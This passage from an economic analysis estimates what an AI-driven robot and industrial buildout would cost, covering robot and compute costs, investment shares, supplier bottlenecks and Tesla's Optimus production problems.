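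The 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, or an average of $150 billion a year over the four years. Developers might well be able to afford that, since it is the same amount as in the original example, where AI revenue is $2 trillion.

The rest of the buildout would cost far more. In the versions of the model that let people's consumption grow, the economy invests 40% to 50% of its output in the first few years, about twice the share the United States invests now. At today's US GDP, that would mean an extra $6 trillion to $9 trillion of investment a year, mostly for power stations, metal production, machinery and buildings. Robots are such a small part of the total that even if they and their chips cost ten times as much, a fully automated economy would still double in just over two years. So AI revenue could plausibly pay for the robots in Binder's schedule, but outside investors would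 have to pay for most of the rest of the buildout.

The schedule is probably too fast for the years just before and after AI reaches that level. Binder assumes investment shifts immediately, though he acknowledges that investors may hesitate and early automated construction may be slow. But the economy may already have moved towards automation by then, which would save time.

### Costs and problems the sums leave out

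The robots would also need computing power. Binder cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computation would match a human brain. On that estimate, the chips and data centre space to run one robot continuously would cost about $14,000 at current prices, nearly half as much as its $30,000 body, or about $425 billion for 30 million robots. Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude, so the true figure could be trivial or larger than the whole cost of the robots. AI developers might receive much of this money if they supplied the AI, but they would have to buy the chips first.

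Assuming that a buildout would consist entirely of humanoids may overstate its cost. *Toward deep automation* argues that humanoids are a poor fit for mass production, where simple machines can each repeat one motion. If such a machine costs a hundredth as much as a humanoid and works ten times as fast, a dollar spent on it produces a thousand times as much. That comparison applies only to tasks that factories repeat millions of times, and somebody has to design and install all the machines. But AI that had already taken over engineering work could do much of the design.

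Suppliers are already a problem at small volumes. A commenter on Todd's article objects that a factory is rarely the only limit on production, because it depends on several layers of suppliers, and that a robot's joints need much finer tolerances than most car parts. The commenter expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That may be too pessimistic given how fast Chinese output is growing, but Tesla's experience supports the point about suppliers. The company was building several hundred Optimus robots a week by August 2026, and its suppliers couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

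Tesla has built much of its production capacity before developing a robot worth mass-producing. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of a line designed to make a million robots a year is in place at Tesla's Fremont factory, but that Elon Musk expects the line to take at least another year to reach full speed. Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing and data collection, and those in its factories do specific programmed tasks under supervision. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks so that the AI can learn general skills. At $100,000 each, these robots would cost $1 billion to $2 billion before they earned anything. An AI developer with $10 billion a year to spare could pay for several such programmes, which might help a buildout more than ordering hundreds of thousands of robots that can't yet do the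 work.

Musk hopes to deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to improve the hands and the AI and make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. A $30,000 robot that lasted only a month wouldn't pay for itself even if it worked around the clock at $30 an hour, because it would earn only about $22,000.
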